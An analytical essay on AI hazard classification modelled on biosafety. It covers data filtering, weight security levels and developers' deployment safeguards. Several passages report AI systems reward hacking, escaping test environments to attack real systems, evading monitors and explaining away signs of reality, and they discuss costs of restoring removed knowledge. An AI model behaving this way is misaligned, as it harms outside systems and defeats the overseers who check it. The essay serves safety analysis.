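Maiwald and colleagues tested a case where the data is mostly public. They trained protein models, which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For some models, they left viral proteins out of the training data. On non-viral proteins, these filtered models improved with size about as much as the unfiltered ones. On viral proteins, their improvement in predicting the effects of mutations was only 36 percent of the unfiltered models'.

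Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all the lost performance, and cost less than $80 in computing even for the largest model. The computing needed for one of the tasks rose roughly 30 to 80 times as model size rose twentyfold, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters. If a model 100 times larger than the largest tested cost 1,000 times as much to restore, the bill would still be under $80,000, well within the budget of the attacker that OpenAI assumed. These tests measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how such scores translate into an ability to cause harm.

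In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford are more hopeful about the cost, suggesting that a developer could train the filtered content back in fairly efficiently, while an adversary would find it quite expensive. Whether the expense would deter an adversary depends on their budget, and the sums in the two studies above would deter only those with little money.

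Better training methods could raise the cost. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to regain the knowledge as a model with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $100 estimate for *Deep Ignorance*, the cost would still be about $2,000.

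Researchers also dispute whether the original advantage was real. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested two published models from *Deep Ignorance*. They found that a change that took little compute and left each model's outputs the same could erase or even reverse the filtered model's advantage. They also constructed a toy model that contains no information about a task but learns it perfectly in one step. A model's lack of knowledge about a task at release therefore does not by itself prove that the model will be slow to learn it.

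Their experiment covered a few hundred updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original study, so it does not settle how the models compare under longer attacks. They accept that filtering can be useful, but their result weakens the best evidence that it is durable, because a realistic adversary could easily make the same change.

On present evidence, filtering training data lowers a model's hazard class only against an adversary who lacks the removed data. Developers should count filtering as containment when anyone can download that data. If governments restricted access to the most dangerous data, as Maiwald and colleagues suggest may be necessary, filtering it out could count towards the hazard class, as the vaccine does for rabies.

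A newer approach avoids some of this difficulty. Maiwald and colleagues describe training techniques that concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model, which the developer can remove before release. The developer then has a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The two could have separate hazard classes, as a pathogen and its vaccine strain do, but the developer would first have to test how easily someone could restore the removed knowledge.

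### Whether the line depends on who holds the weights

A critic could object that the persistence test measures access more than it measures the model. Refusal training persists against a customer who can only send messages to a hosted model, although clever prompts sometimes get around it. It does not persist against someone who has downloaded the weights. The same weights would therefore have a low hazard class while the developer held them and a higher one after a leak. But access is part of W, the context of use, which H is supposed to exclude.

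The objection succeeds against any version of the test in which the adversary's access varies. The remedy is to assume that the adversary always has the weights, even if the developer keeps them secure. Refusal training then counts as containment for every model, and a leak changes A, the controls actually achieved, but not the hazard class. Anthropic made a similar point in a footnote to version 2.2. It wrote that its tests of the ASL-3 deployment safeguards might be impossible to pass if the weights were public, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards so easily.

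Leaving safeguards out of the hazard class makes a well-guarded model look more dangerous than it is to its customers. But the record also includes a containment level, where the developer gets credit for refusals, classifiers and security.

Specifying an adversary's access leaves their money, data and methods open, so the objection still partly holds. An attacker with $100 might restore what a filter removed, but only with the right dataset. A model's hazard class can also rise without any change to its weights if someone publishes a better method of attack. Inspecting the weights alone therefore cannot determine the class. A model's hazard class is more like a pathogen's risk group, which also depends on what people can do at the time, than like the mass of a piece of plutonium.

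A developer can deal with much of this by stating its assumptions. OpenAI, for example, could state that gpt-oss is below High against an attacker with the weights, a million dollars or more and the methods of 2025. Such statements will be hard to compare until developers test in the same way. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies of durability use different attacks, assumptions and measures, and it offers a common set of tests, with results for 21 open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a key gap in the evidence on how well safeguards for open-weight models work in the real world.

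The date matters most for open-weight models. If a new attack raises the hazard class of a hosted model, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a developer who plans to publish weights needs a wider margin below the threshold to allow for several years of cheaper computing and better attacks.

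## One AI model under different safeguards in different uses

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anthropic's system card describes them as two configurations with "the same underlying model weights". In the notation used for pathogens, H is identical and only W and the safeguards differ, as they do between a blood test for HIV and a large culture of the virus. Anthropic kept both names for version 5.1, whose system card again describes cybersecurity safeguards on Fable.

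A developer may keep, use or share a model in at least eight settings:

| Setting | Who has access | What can go wrong | Safeguards that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A few employees | Theft | Access limits, encryption, isolated storage |
| Training | Researchers | Theft; the model learns to cheat, or acts outside its training environment | Weight security, isolation, monitoring, checks on the training tasks |
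| Internal research | Employees and the AI agents they run | Sabotage or accidental damage to the company's own systems | Tests of the model's behavior before use, monitoring, limits on what agents can reach |
| Capability testing | Staff and outside testers | A model without its usual safeguards reaches real systems | A sealed environment, a clear scope, live monitoring |
| Public product | Anyone | Misuse by strangers | Refusals, classifiers, action against abusive accounts |
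| Vetted specialists | Approved organizations | Misuse by an insider or an impostor | Vetting, secure accounts, logs |
| Customer fine-tuning | Customers who train their own version | The extra training removes refusals | Checks on the training data and the result; classifiers outside the model |
| Released weights | Anyone, permanently | Misuse that the developer can neither see nor stop | Whatever the developer did to the model before release |

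### Storage and training

A stored model isn't running, so theft is nearly the only concern. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed temporary measures, such as keeping weights on an isolated, single-purpose network, when the weights needed ASL-3 security that the company couldn't yet fully provide.

The rule for training was similar. Once a model required ASL-3 security, Anthropic would not train another of equal or greater capability until that security was in place. But in a footnote, Anthropic considered the security standard "alone sufficient to continue training", whether or not the deployment safeguards were ready. This makes sense if the dangers are theft and misuse by customers, because customers can't use a model that is still being trained.

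It is less sensible if the model can do damage itself, and much training now lets a model run code and use other software. In August 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run with tools. It has since added controls meant to stop a single breach from giving a model access to the internet or other internal networks. In September OpenAI wrote that the danger of a model taking unauthorized actions applies to internal development as well as release.

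A model can also become more dangerous during training, and protecting its weights from theft does not prevent this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking, which means earning rewards without doing the assigned task. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems. Its researchers also deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it had not misbehaved as much before that training.

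### Use inside the company

A developer may use a model internally without releasing it to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use both Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work. An agent inside the company may be able to reach code and computers that no customer's session can, so the same weights can do more damage there.

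Developers have not always kept up with this. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic's August risk report discloses a case in which internal agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Anthropic is now building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than it intends. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that its Astra model must pass before staff can use it, and the encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

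Anthropic overlooked the contractors who rate its model's answers, a group separate from both staff and ordinary customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's weapons classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people used them. This eleven-month gap led Anthropic to worsen its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The company had announced the classifiers as part of its ASL-3 protections, so a single label for the model would have been accurate for the public product but not for the version contractors used.

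### Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for partners

A September report by Anthropic (2026) describes cases from the previous nine months in which strangers misused its public Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable 5 is more capable than any of these, so Anthropic gave it more safeguards.

Fable's new classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the development of frontier AI, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the app tells the user. Anthropic reports in its launch post that this happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. With these safeguards, Fable performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, according to the system card, although the model can do far more without them.

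Anthropic removes these safeguards by subject. Members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend critical software, get the model without the cyber safeguards. At launch, Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. It would be hard to rank these two groups on a single scale of safeguards.

According to the system card, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 to find out what the weights can do, and Fable 5 to find out what a member of the public would experience. Both use the same weights, so Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5 can give attackers significant help with biological weapons also applies to the weights behind Fable 5.

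General release creates some dangers that do not come from malicious customers and that weapons classifiers would not reduce. Other AI developers and major governments can now use the model, so the system card considers whether the model might undermine the developers' research or the governments' decisions.

Safeguards can change after release while the weights stay the same. At launch, Fable passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, a policy Anthropic admitted was stricter than ideal. Anthropic later retrained the biology classifier to trigger on far fewer harmless requests. It also suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. It could do this because the weights had stayed on computers that it or its partners controlled.

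### Fewer safeguards for trusted users

Anthropic had planned for such exceptions well before Mythos. Its October 2024 notes on its ASL-3 plans described a tiered system for judging partners by their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work. This vetting would be a "compensating control" for the safeguards Anthropic relaxed.

Under the ASL-3 deployment standard in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could share a version of a model with reduced safeguards if it showed that other controls gave "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining user vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response plans. NIH allows a similar trade between physical and biological containment.

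NIH has a laboratory measure for biological containment, the share of organisms that survive. It is harder to show that a classifier and a vetting process are equivalent. Testers can attack a classifier thousands of times and count the failures, but a developer may approve a few hundred organizations and never learn that approving one of them was a mistake. Anthropic's two criteria are reasonable, but neither includes a figure to compare with a classifier's failure rate.

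OpenAI runs a similar program, Daybreak, for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers of access in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue provides the GPT-5.6 Sol model without its system-level cyber safeguards, and Daybreak Red provides a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* adds that OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on Sol, trained it for security research and designed it to refuse less often.

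Daybreak Blue therefore changes only the controls around the model, while Daybreak Red also changes the weights. If the extra training only removed refusals, both models would be in the same hazard class under the persistence test. If it also made the model better at hacking, GPT-5.6-Cyber needs its own hazard assessment.

Under its partner program, OpenAI lets approved companies build its cyber models into their own security products and client work, so organizations that OpenAI has not vetted can also benefit from the models. The safeguards depend partly on how well each partner controls its own customers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addressed a related problem by requiring Anthropic to document how a model would meet the deployment standard in a partner's environment, where the safeguards might be different.

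### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI put the model on general release as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

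OpenAI restricted the most dangerous use of its Critical-rated model rather than keeping the model from the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. Fortune (2026) describes the testers as a handful of partners, including the US government and some companies that OpenAI did not name. Daybreak Blue users were to get access later.

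The ordinary version had a faster release schedule. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), organizations in Daybreak received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to get it within days.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it has assessed as higher risk, so two members of the public could send the same question to the same model and get different answers. The rating stays Critical for both of them, and for the testers with full access, because it describes what the model can do with the right tools.

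One safeguard applies to both OpenAI's own use of Astra and its customers' use. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop activity that looks unauthorized. But OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Both uses share this weakness because they rely on the same kind of monitor, although OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra is less inclined than Sol to break rules.

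On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card covering another new use, "dots", which are always-on agents that run on the model. These agents work continuously on their user's affairs, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops, so it made sense to document them separately. A laboratory is likewise supposed to revisit its risk assessment when a procedure changes.

### Tests that reached real systems

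Capability testers work with a model's usual safeguards off. In cybersecurity, they also give it hacking tasks, often thousands of times. Three sets of tests in 2026 ended with models acting on systems outside the exercise:

| Test | Date | Connection to the internet | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber evaluation | July | Sealed, but the agents escaped | About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
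| Evaluations of Claude models in a third party's environment | Disclosed 30 July | Open by mistake | Three incidents; Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs |
| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body | 25 to 28 July | Open on purpose | 19 actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs |

The count of OpenAI's agents comes from METR's investigation, published in August. The British figures come from the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

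Mythos 5, one of the models that went wrong, has the same weights as Fable 5, which Anthropic was offering to the public. The testers ran it without cyber safeguards and gave it a hacking task and, in the British tests, an open connection. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If that is right, a model that was acceptable for millions of customers to use with safeguards was too dangerous to run under the conditions of its evaluation.

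The difference in rates fits this explanation. Models acted on the live internet in about 8 percent of the British runs, while Anthropic's review found about one incident per 47,000 runs. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the organizations may have counted different things and most of the runs Anthropic reviewed probably had no open connection. The review may also have missed some incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked Anthropic which models and period the review covered and whether it could affirm that there were only three incidents.

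Besides the test conditions, Anthropic blames two failings in the models: a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and reasoning that explained away signs that the systems were real. The testers' instructions made this worse because they told Claude it had no internet access when it did, and because one fictional target had the same name as a real website.

OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the model matters. OpenAI simulated a hacking evaluation with tempting targets that were out of bounds. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to reach them in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, although it is the better hacker. This was OpenAI's own simulation, and a model that behaves well in one test may behave badly in another. Still, the results mean that a hazard profile should record both a model's skill and how readily it oversteps its instructions.

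The new precautions depend on the activity. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, then resumed them under new practices. By default, testers must now isolate the environment from the internet, check the isolation before every evaluation, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it live. These practices do not apply to customers of the safeguarded Fable 5. Anthropic is writing similar practices for its Mythos 5 partners, who also use the model without cyber safeguards.

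### Fine-tuning and released weights

Customers who fine-tune a model on the developer's computers can change its weights without ever having a copy of them. Anthropic warned that its deployment tests might be impossible to pass if a model's weights were public, or if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation.

The qualification "without moderation" matters because a developer that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data, test whether the new version still refuses harmful requests, and keep running its classifiers outside the model. The developer can do none of this once a customer has downloaded the weights.

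Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show seven things before deploying a model under the ASL-3 standard. At least three (quick repair of weaknesses, continued monitoring and controls on trusted users) depend on the company still being able to see or change how people use the model. A developer that releases a model's weights would have to meet the whole standard through changes to the model itself. The evidence on refusal training and data filtering suggests that it could not do so for a model past the CBRN-3 threshold.

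### How far the likeness to a laboratory goes

Microbes and models can both be copied, but the main difference is that identical copies of a model work in many settings at once, often for the same company. Someone has to physically carry a culture from one laboratory room to another, whereas Anthropic could connect its model to a new platform for contractors without anyone noticing that the classifiers were missing. A developer therefore needs a list of every route by which people or programs can reach a model, with the safeguards on each.

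The bigger difficulty is that someone has to know W to apply R = f(H, W). A biosafety committee reads a protocol before the work starts, but Fable 5 users don't submit one, so the classifiers have to infer the task from each request as it arrives and decide which model should answer. They will sometimes stop a student with an innocent question, and they can miss a dangerous project split into innocent-looking requests. This is partly why Anthropic now keeps 30 days of data on all use of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and models of similar capability. OpenAI has likewise made its safeguards better at taking several conversations into account.

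AI agents complicate this further because they can replace the declared procedure with a different one, which a microbe cannot do even if it escapes. In the evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July, the testers had declared an exercise against simulated targets, and the model then did something else.

Specialist access is closer to laboratory practice, because an organization applies in advance and describes what it wants to do. But laboratory staff have to be there in person, whereas anyone with a partner's login can pass as the partner. Someone who steals a Glasswing member's password can use the model without its cyber safeguards until the theft is noticed. Vetting the organization does not prevent this, so the developer also has to secure the accounts and monitor their use after approval.

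## Security levels for model weights as a separate scale

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without the classifiers, vetting and monitoring that surround it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organization RAND set out a scale for AI developers to use in protecting weights against theft. The scale resembles the four biosafety levels. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

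### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND first sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources and skill behind them. Each class can do everything the class below it can. A security level is the protection needed against the class with the same number:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; controls on access to sensitive data |
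| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without easily copying them; approval by more than one person for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no personal devices near the weights |
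| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which run only a handful | A network with no outside connection; supervision of everyone who enters |

SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. RAND assumes that the strongest attackers know of many unreported software flaws, so any single layer may fail.

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 routes for stealing weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons, in nine categories. RAND then used the experts' views to score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each defence goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the route it defends against. Eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for the first three classes, so a company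 that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. Other routes are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

The limit on data leaving the system suits weights particularly well because those of a frontier model take up terabytes. If the hardware lets out 1 megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy a 2-terabyte model, which gives the security team time to notice. But answers to customers are subject to the same limit, and the experts disagreed sharply about whether the limit could work without harming legitimate use.

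The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. For the top levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND's wording reflects this disagreement. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

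"SL3" can refer to a result (criminal syndicates fail to steal the weights) or to RAND's list of measures for achieving it. The IAEA's security levels for radioactive sources refer only to results. A company could implement RAND's whole list and still have its weights stolen if someone left a spare copy on a badly protected server. RAND warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for a gap elsewhere, just as good doors in a laboratory do not make up for a lack of respirators.

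### What a security level leaves out

A security level describes which attackers should be unable to steal a model's weights, regardless of what the model can do. RAND leaves it to others to decide how much security a given model needs. Danger to the public is one reason to secure a model, and the money spent training it is another. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million.

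Hazard and security can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Low security | High security |
|---|---|---|
| **Low hazard** | A chess program that anyone can download | A trading firm's model for predicting prices |
| **High hazard** | An open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a weapon | Claude Mythos 5 under Anthropic's ASL-3 protections |

The trading model could not help anyone hurt people, but a competitor with a copy could wipe out the firm's profits, so the firm might well pay for SL3. Someone who read SL3 as a danger rating would group this model with one that can help terrorists.

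The dangerous open-weight model is hypothetical. Hardly any developers of open-weight models have published worst-case tests, so it is hard to tell whether any current model fits this description. RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies of a model once its weights are public. Even if the model's abilities called for SL4, that protection could have helped only before publication. A leak has the same effect as publication, and RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

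Developers also treat weight security and capability thresholds separately in their policies. METR compared these policies and found measures to secure the weights in 11 but capability thresholds in only 9. At least two developers therefore promise to secure their weights without naming a dangerous capability that would trigger those measures.

The level also doesn't measure risk, because it leaves out how often people try to steal the weights. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. Suppose two developers are at the same level, and each has a system that stops 98 percent of the operations it was built to stop. A developer that faces one such operation a year has a 2 percent chance of losing its weights that year. One that faces 30 has a chance of about 45 percent, if the attempts are independent.

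### Pairing capabilities with security levels

Because the scales are separate, a developer must write a rule to connect them. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the recommended security levels in its framework to show where it most needed to prevent theft. Its lowest recommendation is 2+, which is not one of RAND's five levels, much as "BSL-2+" is not one of the four biosafety levels. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote when announcing version 3.0 of the framework that it also applies some security measures before a model reaches any threshold.

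Anthropic has written two such rules. The first, in version 2.2 of its policy, used its own ASL standards. The second, in version 3.0, refers to RAND's scale:

| Ability | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic's advice to the industry, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help novices make known biological weapons | 2+ | ASL-3, against most non-state attackers | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
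| Help expert teams make new biological weapons | No separate entry | ASL-4 expected | Roughly SL4 |
| Greatly speed up AI research | 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation | At least ASL-4, against states | Roughly SL4 |

Each company words its thresholds differently, so the abilities in each row are similar but not identical. The first row shows three different security standards for nearly the same ability, two of them from Anthropic. In 2025 Anthropic wanted to stop organized criminals from stealing a model that could help novices. Its 2026 advice to the industry calls only for protection against opportunistic theft of such a model, although Anthropic promises to keep its own stronger protections.

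Anthropic's references to SL4 appear in a column of recommendations for all developers, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. In the next column, Anthropic itself plans at least ASL-3 protections against new weapons and, for automated AI research, "moonshot" research projects on security. In the notation used for pathogens, Anthropic's view of R is roughly SL4, but it has not promised that A will reach that level.

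Version 3.0 also has a row for sabotage by a model, with no security level. Protection against theft would do little to prevent such sabotage, because the model that might cause the harm is already in use inside the company.

### The change to ASL-3 security in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first released a model under the standard. The standard is meant to protect model weights against most attackers, including criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. Before the change, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders whether or not they were working for a state.

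In a footnote, Anthropic defines the second group, sophisticated insiders, as people who have continuing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. Basic insiders have neither. The distinction depends on access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker in the accounts department who can't request access is a basic insider.

On its page of updates, Anthropic called this a "minor revision, amending a footnote". It gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security:

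- For CBRN-3, the danger is that large numbers of people use an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much.
- For AI R&D-4, the danger is mostly that a model sabotages work inside the company, and a model can do that without anyone stealing it.

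Critics thought the change could be large because Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights". If the phrase covered every machine on which researchers run or adjust a model, much of the technical staff might count as sophisticated. The critics also pointed out that criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own engineers from copying the weights may struggle to stop a gang that has an engineer's password. RAND similarly makes insider threats a central concern of SL3, partly because the same defences work against outsiders posing as staff.

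The timing also made critics wonder whether Anthropic had found that it could not meet the old standard just as it needed to apply that standard to Claude Opus 4. They accepted that there were innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep up, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was true.

Anthropic's argument about CBRN-3 is reasonable if an employee steals the weights for personal use, since that gives only one more person the model. It is weaker if the employee publishes them. Publication gives everyone an unguarded model, as a universal jailbreak does, but Anthropic can fix a jailbreak and cannot recall the weights. The argument therefore depends on such thefts being very unlikely, and Anthropic's published reasons do not include an estimate of their likelihood.

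Anthropic's reason for AI R&D-4 is harder to accept, because if the danger did not depend on theft, it is unclear why the company required a standard against theft for models past that threshold. As the critics argued, a stolen model that can do a junior researcher's work would also help a less careful competitor develop AI faster.

People were still arguing over the footnote well after the launch. One critic asked whether it covered staff at the cloud companies whose computers run Anthropic's models. He had expected the exclusion to apply to 50 to 100 people, but thought Anthropic's reading implied 2,000 to 3,000. An Anthropic employee replied that he had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorized access to the weights, and was unsure why the footnote referred to systems instead. He believed Anthropic met its standard, including against cloud staff without such access.

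The name "ASL-3 Security Standard" stayed the same, so a claim about ASL-3 security needs a version number. A claim on 13 May that a model needed ASL-3 security and a claim on 15 May that a model had it referred to different lists of attackers. Despite the shared number, a model could also meet ASL-3 security under version 2.2 and still fall short of RAND's SL3, which includes the insiders that Anthropic had excluded.

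### SL5 and isolated computing clusters

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It expected that developers would need help from national security agencies, and that some measures would take years to put in place.

SL5 would keep all weights, except the copies that serve customers, in an isolated cluster, a set of computers with no connection to the outside world. The copies that serve customers are the main difficulty because a public product has to answer requests over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf tools could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It proposed developing special hardware that would hold the weights and respond only to a narrow set of requests, like the devices that already protect encryption keys.

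A developer could more easily isolate a model that only its own researchers use, but they would have to work without the internet and could not take large amounts of data out of the room. The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about measures like these, which slow work down and make it harder to collaborate. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few tens, while others thought that unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests that software that lets researchers use a model without copying it would ease the conflict.

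An isolated network and a slow connection also hinder a model that tries to copy itself to an outside computer, a danger that RAND's scale leaves out. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the October 2024 version of the policy, points out that Anthropic's first policy used "containment" for protection against both theft and escape, while the new one covered only security against theft. Background checks on staff hinder a thief but not an escaping model, so a cluster built to SL5 could still need separate controls on the model inside, especially after the escapes from test environments in 2026.

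By April 2026, Anthropic had launched its moonshot projects, which explore unconventional ways to protect models from the world's best-resourced attackers, RAND's fifth class. Anthropic's recommendations, however, stop at SL4.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach from model weights to the methods that make AI models better, which a thief could take instead. It lists 44 routes of attack and defines five "insight security levels". Isolating a cluster is not enough to protect these methods, because an employee can give away an important one in a short conversation, and a visitor can read one off a screen. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel. The lower levels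 require much less, and RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow many of their practices.

A rival with enough computing power could use stolen methods to train a comparable model, so a developer that protects its weights at SL5 might still lose most of its advantage. As in 2024, the researchers let each organization decide what to protect and from whom.

### Whether the right level depends on the thief

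One objection to separate scales is that a theft matters only if the model adds to what the thief can already do. A model that can guide a novice through making a known weapon is of little use to a state with a weapons programme. On this view, the choice of security level depends on what likely thieves can already do as well as on the model's abilities.

Anthropic reasoned this way in version 2.2. It excluded states that specifically target the company, and about ten other groups with comparable resources, from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard. Its reason was that further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm.

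An invented example with three possible thieves shows how the choice works:

| Thief | Level needed to stop it | Gain from a model that guides novices | Gain from a model that helps experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist group with hired hackers and no biologists | SL3 | Large | Small, because nobody in the group can follow the advice |
| A state with good hackers and a modest weapons programme | SL4 | Small | Large |
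| A state with the best hackers and an advanced weapons programme | SL5 | Small | Small |

The developer has to stop every thief with a large gain. The first model therefore needs SL3, and the second needs SL4. In symbols, let c(t) be the level that stops thief t. Then

R = max c(t), taken over every thief t who would gain more than the developer is willing to accept.

The objection is correct that R depends on the thief, which is a reason to include the thief in the rule, as the IAEA does when it lets regulators raise the security level of a radioactive source in response to a threat. The scales can still stay separate, because a new terrorist group changes neither the first model's hazard class nor the meaning of SL3.

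A hazard class contains some assumption about people, since whether a model "helps novices" depends on what a novice can do unaided. NIH similarly grades microbes by their effect on a healthy adult, then leaves each laboratory to consider its own staff. A developer can likewise grade a model for a fixed kind of user, then consider who might actually try to steal the weights when it chooses how to secure them.

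It is harder to predict who will end up with the weights. If the state with the modest programme steals the first model and passes it to the terrorists, SL3 is no longer enough, even though the state gained little. Skilled hackers may also lack other skills, so a criminal gang might steal a model it has no use for and sell it. These possibilities are reasons for more security than the thief's own gain would suggest. A developer has even less reason to choose weaker security based on the thief's abilities when the model can speed up AI research, because almost any competitor would gain from it.

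Politics can also change the recommended security level. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers and states inside such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their weights. If a powerful rival joined, the recommended level could fall even though the model and the rival's hackers were as capable as before.

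The scales also affect each other through cyberattack, because a model that is good at hacking can help people steal other models. Criminals who get hold of such a model may be able to use attack routes that RAND's experts thought only states could manage. RAND cautioned in 2024 that its feasibility scores were estimates for that time and might change substantially. A company that reached SL3 in 2024 would have to test its defences again, against criminals equipped with the models of 2026.

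## Checking that a laboratory or an AI safeguard meets its level

After a developer decides that its weights need SL3 protection, somebody still has to check whether its systems provide it. Engineers who secure factories and railways distinguish between the level of protection they need, the level their equipment can provide, and the level they actually have. Well-equipped laboratories have let pathogens escape because the protection they had fell short of what they needed, and AI safeguards can fall short in the same way. AI safeguards are harder to test, though, because a misuse classifier has to stop people who try something else when it blocks them, while a laboratory's air filter only has to stop particles.

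### Target, capability and achieved levels

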